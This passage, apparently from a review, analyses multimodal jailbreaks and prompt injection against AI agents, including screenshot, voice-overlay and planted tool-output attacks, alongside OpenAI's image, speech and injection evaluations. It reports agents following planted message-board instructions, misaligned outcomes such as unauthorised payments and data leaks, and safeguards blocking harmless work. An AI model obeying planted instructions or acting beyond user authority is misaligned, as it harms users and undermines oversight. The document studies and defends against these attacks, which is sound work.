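Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences, including warning the model and blurring the picture, and none brought the success rate close to zero on all three models. The best defence overall was to extract the picture's text, mark it as untrusted and give it to the model along with the picture. This lowered the tool-call rates to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so an attacker who knew about it could achieve higher rates.

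Another approach is to check each screenshot before the agent sees it. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built a detector that looks for unusually smooth areas in the image. It also extracts text from the original screenshot and from a version with light areas inverted, then searches that text for phrases such as requests for passwords. They tested it on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images.

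| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 66% | 9% | 1.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o with a detection prompt | 55% | 0% | 14.5 seconds |
| Best of five text-based detectors | 29% | 0% | 1.3 seconds, plus text extraction |

The share of attacks caught is an average over eight kinds of attack, and every detector in the table did much better on some kinds than on others. The other four text-based detectors caught 7% of attacks or less.

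SnapGuard's false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Its 9% false alarm rate is an average of 4% for pictures with text in them and 14% for full screenshots, which are what a computer-use agent mostly sees. At 14%, a harmless task with 20 screenshots would set off about three false alarms. GPT-4o avoided them in this test, but it took 14.5 seconds per screenshot, which would add almost five minutes to the same task.

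### Commands played over a user's voice

A voice agent can pick up speech from anyone nearby. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested whether an attacker could add a command while the user was talking. They mixed disguised commands into recordings of harmless requests, using ten methods that included ultrasound, distortion and foreign languages. They gave the recordings to 11 models with simulated tools, and a language model helped judge whether each had followed the attacker's command.

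The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, at 27.0%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42% of harmless requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks may have succeeded less often against Flash-Lite because it often failed to interpret the attacker's instructions, as it did with users' requests.

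These rates come from recordings mixed on a computer. The team also played attacks aloud near real devices, including a commercial phone with a built-in agent. Some still worked from several metres away, though attacks generally grew weaker with distance.

As a defence, Liu and colleagues separated each recording into voices and blocked it if a second speaker seemed to be giving a command. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%. The system wrongly blocked none of 200 harmless requests with background noise from a public station, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a meeting room. The team suggested asking the user to confirm suspicious commands instead, which would avoid blocking harmless requests but could mean frequent interruptions in a room full of people.

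## How developers' published safeguards changed after 2024

OpenAI's 2023 system card for image input reported how often ChatGPT refused screenshots of text jailbreaks. Its 2026 cards cover jailbreaks in far more detail, but OpenAI tests images separately, with forbidden requests that it doesn't describe as jailbreaks. For speech, OpenAI now publishes scores based on real users' recordings, but no figures for the altered sounds that researchers have used to attack audio models.

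OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) in April. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on new voice models for ChatGPT, followed on 8 July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. These cards can't show whether Google, Anthropic or Meta tested their own models more or less thoroughly than OpenAI did.

| Card | Image or sound tests | Attacks tested | Some published results | Safeguards around the model |
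|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Forbidden requests with an image | Multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection | Images: 98.1% to 98.7% safe | Conversation monitor, action against abusive accounts |
| GPT-Live-1 | Real and synthetic speech | Altered audio, tried by human testers | Speech: 82% to 100% safe | Live checks that can interrupt or end a call |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Forbidden requests with an image | Multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection | Images: 97.5% to 99.9% safe | Classifiers inside the model, live scanning, checks across conversations |
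| GPT-6 Astra | Forbidden requests with an image | Fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection | Outside injection test: 8.5% attack success in 15 tries | Classifiers, monitoring whenever the model uses tools |

### The not_unsafe score

OpenAI introduced its current image test in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks in a browser. Each prompt combines text and an image in a request that OpenAI's rules forbid. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of answers without forbidden content:

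$$\text{not\_unsafe} = 1 - \frac{\text{answers with forbidden content}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A score of 0.975 means that one answer in 40 broke the rules. Every other answer counts as a pass, including a refusal, a safe partial answer, or an off-topic reply from a model that misread the picture. For this reason, Pan and colleagues excluded inputs that the model misunderstood from their video and sound tests. The score also doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that include pictures.

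OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, so the score describes the model alone. Its 2023 result for screenshots combined the model's refusals with those of a separate system, so it does not show how often the model itself refused.

The next table gives the scores as percentages. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 columns come from Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a web page that collects benchmark results, and appear to use the same test. The other columns come from the GPT-5.6 card, and a dash marks a category the card omits.

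| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 96.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Illicit behaviour | 94.6 | 98.8 | – | – | – | – |
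| Attack planning | 95.6 | 100.0 | – | – | – | – |

The scores in the first four rows range from 96.4% to 99.9%, with no steady trend. On extremism, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers about five times as often as GPT-5.4 (2.5% compared with 0.5%). OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was generally on par with earlier models and that its minor declines were not statistically significant.

That is hard to check because the image tables don't include the number of prompts. GPT-5.4's score of 99.9% on self-harm implies at least 667 answers, since one unsafe answer in a smaller set would give a lower score. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% in the same category. If each model had answered 667 different prompts once, GPT-5.5 would have given nine unsafe answers and GPT-5.4 one, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Yet OpenAI described GPT-5.5's minor declines as insignificant too. It may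 have used fewer prompts and repeated each one several times, which would make the gap less significant because repeated answers to one prompt are weaker evidence than answers to different prompts.

The same model's score can also change between cards. GPT-5.5's share of safe answers on the hate test rose from 98.1% in April to 99.9% in July. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from recent versions of older models and can vary. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were the same in both cards, so an update to GPT-5.5 or a fresh run of the test is a more likely cause than a change to the test. The change was as large as most differences between generations, so small gains and losses in the table don't mean much.

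For Astra, OpenAI renamed the measure "safe completion". It is still the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's rules, but its definition now mentions the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on image requests. Astra's score for hate was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Old image tests and newer text tests

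OpenAI dropped two of its six image categories, illicit behaviour and attack planning. In April 2026, it explained that its general tests of disallowed content already measured those harms. These tests use difficult examples from real conversations, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether any contain images.

GPT-4o scored lowest in the two dropped categories. GPT-5 Thinking later scored 98.8% and 100% in them, which left little further improvement to measure. The categories still matter to jailbreak research despite these high scores, because FigStep and MM-SafetyBench both include requests for help with illegal activity, and OpenAI's image table no longer has a score to compare with their results.

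OpenAI has good reason to retire tests on which every model scores about 99%, because they can't show which model is safer. For text, the company therefore built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models had not given ideal responses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% on violent illicit behaviour and 70.8% on gore in these tests, so a later model has room to improve. OpenAI cautions that such failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

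The image test is too easy, the same problem that led OpenAI to replace its older text tests. GPT-4o already scored at least 98% in three of the four remaining categories, yet OpenAI was still using the test for Astra in September 2026. A harder version could start from real conversations in which a picture led a model to give an unsafe answer.

OpenAI's estimates of failures in ordinary use don't cover images either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company sampled past ChatGPT conversations that weren't multimodal, had the new model rewrite the last answer and used an automatic system to look for violations. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy.

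### Jailbreak tests that don't mention pictures

Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with a harder one in which an attacker talks to the model over several turns. Tests of Astra used both this kind of attack and a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity.

The fixed prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, including its automated red-teaming agent, GPT-Red. Astra refused most of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer, as OpenAI expected from the way it had made the prompts. Prompts chosen because they worked against one model will usually work less well on another, even if the two models are equally safe overall, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage.

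OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. A high score on that half is evidence that Astra learned something more general than how to recognise one attacker's habits.

The multi-turn test gives a fairer comparison because the attackers can probe whichever model they face and change their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every attempt in a series, which is a more demanding measure than the image score. A model that is safe 99% of the time would withstand all of a hundred independent attempts only 36.6% of the time. OpenAI found that Astra did better on this test than the company's earlier models, against attackers quite different from those Astra had trained with.

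OpenAI describes the fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks without mentioning images or sound. Its descriptions of the image test mention forbidden requests but no attempt to disguise them. Two later OpenAI documents keep this division, with separate sections for vision, jailbreaks and prompt injection: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026).

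The image jailbreak FigStep still worked on LLaVA after Zong and colleagues had trained the model to refuse harmful text, so researchers need to test directly whether training against text jailbreaks also protects a model from image jailbreaks.

### The same models under attack

Outside tests of the same models show that the image score is a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-4o scored 98.9% for hate, according to Wizwand, but the attacker trained by Cui, Pang and colleagues succeeded on 93.9% of hate-speech questions with the same model. Their test used different questions, a different judge and possibly a different version of GPT-4o, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The attacker kept searching for requests that worked, while OpenAI's test measured answers to a set of forbidden requests.

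Simpler outside tests produced results closer to OpenAI's. Only 2.2% of MMJailBench's fixed prompts succeeded on GPT-5. The difference is larger for more elaborate attacks, such as *TempJail*'s videos, which succeeded about 70% of the time on the same model.

The optimised images of Zhang, Hu and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.6 for 20.6% of requests about illegal activity. This is one of the categories for which OpenAI no longer publishes an image score.

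OpenAI points out that its tests of the model alone leave out the safeguards in its products, which is a fair reason not to treat a jailbreak of the model as a jailbreak of ChatGPT. The point is less convincing as a reply to outside researchers, because they don't have the weights of OpenAI's closed models and had to send their requests through OpenAI's services, with whatever protection was active there. ChatGPT may still have checks that the developer interface lacks.

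### Speech from real users

OpenAI's tests of spoken requests have changed more than its tests of images. To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI converted questions written for text models into synthetic speech. For GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, it built two new tests based on how people use voice.

The first test uses recordings from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share them. OpenAI removed personal details and chose cases in which the older models, which powered Advanced Voice Mode, had not given ideal answers. For the second test, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table shows the share of safe answers.

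| Category | Real: Advanced Voice Mode | Real: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Personal data | 96% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Hate | – | – | 87% | 100% |
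| Gore | – | – | 61% | 97% |

GPT-Live-1's score for handling illicit behaviour rose sharply in both tests. Its score for emotional reliance, which covers users becoming dependent on the chatbot, rose on synthetic requests but fell on real ones, though OpenAI found that the fall was not statistically significant. The company says that real conversations are often more ambiguous and have longer histories, and that some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers. Synthetic requests tend to be more clearly risky, so they may make a model look safer than it is with actual users.

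Choosing cases that the old models handled badly probably exaggerates the improvement. If two equally safe models each fail one hard request in ten at random, and a tester gives the first model's failures to the second, the second will handle about 90% of them safely and seem much better. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the old models still passed most of the cases it chose. The rise from 74% to 97% on illicit behaviour is large enough that some of it is probably genuine.

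In 2024, OpenAI reported that at least 93% of GPT-4o's spoken answers were safe. In 2026, Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on a model of the same generation, scored between 57% and 90% on a test of synthetic requests. OpenAI deliberately made the newer test harder, which shows how much such scores depend on the choice of questions.

It is less clear how well the new tests measure the effects of sound itself. OpenAI says it transcribes the real recordings, generates the model's response and judges it. The card doesn't specify whether the model receives the recording or the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, the test can't detect a weakness to a panicked or commanding voice. The synthetic test uses speech as input, but it targets difficult content, and the card mentions no variation in tone or background noise.

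OpenAI's red teaming of the GPT-Live models covered altered sound ("audio-specific perturbations"), as well as scams, impersonation and voices that sound like a child's. Internal and external testers, working in several languages, tested the models without system-level safeguards. They started with a version that had no safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI concluded that its fixes for the problems it had found were robust. The card gives no success rates, so the results can't be compared with the 71% that Hughes and colleagues reported for altered speech on GPT-4o.

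The GPT-Live models can listen while they speak. This should reduce the problem Shen and colleagues had in 2024, when ChatGPT treated a pause as the end of a request. It also means a safeguard may have to act before a sentence is finished. OpenAI's system checks the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If it detects a possible problem, it can redirect or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in more serious cases, end the call.

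GPT-Live can also hand difficult work to another OpenAI model, whose safety training shapes the result. OpenAI ran its tests with this arrangement in place to match the product people use, so the scores don't show how safe the voice model is by itself. OpenAI has since published a card for GPT-Live-1.1, listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

### GPT-Red and planted instructions

OpenAI's 2023 system card for image input didn't cover prompt injection. By 2026 the company was testing whether agents follow instructions planted in the material they process, training models to resist those instructions, and publishing the results.

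An earlier test covered connectors, which link a model to outside services, and placed the attacker's instructions in the information that a tool returned to the model. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.1%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 96.3%. OpenAI later dropped this test and another for search and function-calling because recent models scored close to the maximum on them.

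GPT-Red took over as the source of OpenAI's internal injection tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It also plays a part in training. The agent produces attacks, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. The tests cover two situations:

- **Direct attacks**, in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or the system.
- **Indirect attacks**, in which a third party's material tries to make an agent do something the user didn't request.

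OpenAI reports that the defending model's success rate against indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share of these attacks that worked fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Its success rate against direct attacks reached 99.99%.

An agent that reads many web pages may still meet many attacks. If each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed with probability

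$$1 - 0.9979^{100} \approx 19\%$$

At the earlier rate of 3.77%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks succeeds would be about 98%. An ordinary user is unlikely to face a hundred attacks of this quality, but an attacker who can keep trying against one valuable target may get that many attempts.

The card classifies GPT-Red's attacks by who gives the instruction, but doesn't specify whether any of them arrive as images, screenshots or sound. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it, so part of the 99.79% figure may reflect training on the same kind of attack.

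The company Gray Swan ran a more independent test with 1,810 attacks selected from its public red-teaming competition, IPI Arena. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer control, and their aims included stealing data and making unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports that Astra, with safeguards active, had an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

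If every scenario were equally difficult, 8.5% after 15 attempts would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt:

$$1 - (1-0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.0059$$

The true average must be higher if some scenarios are easier than others. Even the lower bound is nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's internal test, although Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards. The difference isn't surprising, because Gray Swan chose its attacks from a competition, while OpenAI generated its own automatically. Gray Swan's result is a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve.

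Gray Swan's computer-use scenarios are probably the closest thing in the Astra card to a test of visual prompt injection, since computer-use agents usually work from screenshots. The card has no separate figure for instructions that the agent read from an image. Such a figure would have been useful because Chen, Tsai and colleagues had found a large gap between fixed and adaptive visual attacks on GPT-5.5.

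OpenAI added another test of planted instructions after agents in its cybersecurity evaluation communicated with one another while breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new test gives an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve access that it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't predict how the models behave in ordinary use.

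### Asking before acting

An agent can do less damage if it has to ask the user before an important step. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, instructions on when to stop for approval, such as before a purchase. In the GPT-5.6 card's test of this behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other cases.

OpenAI later measured the policy's effect by giving agents tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files or accounts, and counting harmful outcomes.

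| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot and Astra, which was already more careful, only a little. It helped most with payments, where there is an obvious moment to ask. It did not reduce data leaks by Astra, perhaps because an agent can disclose information during a step that looks routine.

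OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes and does not describe them as prompt injections. A confirmation can still stop an injected payment if the agent asks for it and the user reads the question. It offers less protection when the attacker's goal resembles the user's own task. For example, an agent that is already sending emails might not ask before sending one more.

### Safeguards that image tests leave out

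OpenAI argues that no single safeguard has to stop every attack. It trains its models to refuse, then adds systems that can intervene if they don't. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, these include activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers the model computes while answering and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations as they happen or look for patterns across several conversations.

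Independent layers can be very effective together. If a model fails on 2.5% of a set of requests, and a classifier misses 10% of those failures, only 0.25% get through:

$$0.025 \times 0.10 = 0.0025$$

But an attack that works on the model may also work on the classifier. If the same requests got past both, the rate would stay close to 2.5%. This could plausibly happen with image jailbreaks, since a text filter can miss a request conveyed by objects in a picture.

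An activation classifier may have an advantage here because text and pictures both affect the model's internal calculations, so it doesn't need a transcript. Experiments on open models give some reason to doubt this advantage. In *V-DEAL*, a harmful video moved one model's internal state towards refusal much less than a harmful typed question did. The signal from a picture or video might therefore be too weak for a classifier trained mainly on typed requests to detect.

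OpenAI also tests its safeguards during development and after release. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI said it would continue the search after release, and would reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreaks. For Astra, it retested jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

Stronger safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they would sometimes interfere with harmless work. OpenAI let users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. OpenAI says the Astra model itself became both safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either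 good or harmful purposes when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

A useful test of the whole system would measure how often adaptive attacks in pictures and speech get harmful answers from the finished product. It would also need to measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests. OpenAI could publish both rates without describing the attacks.
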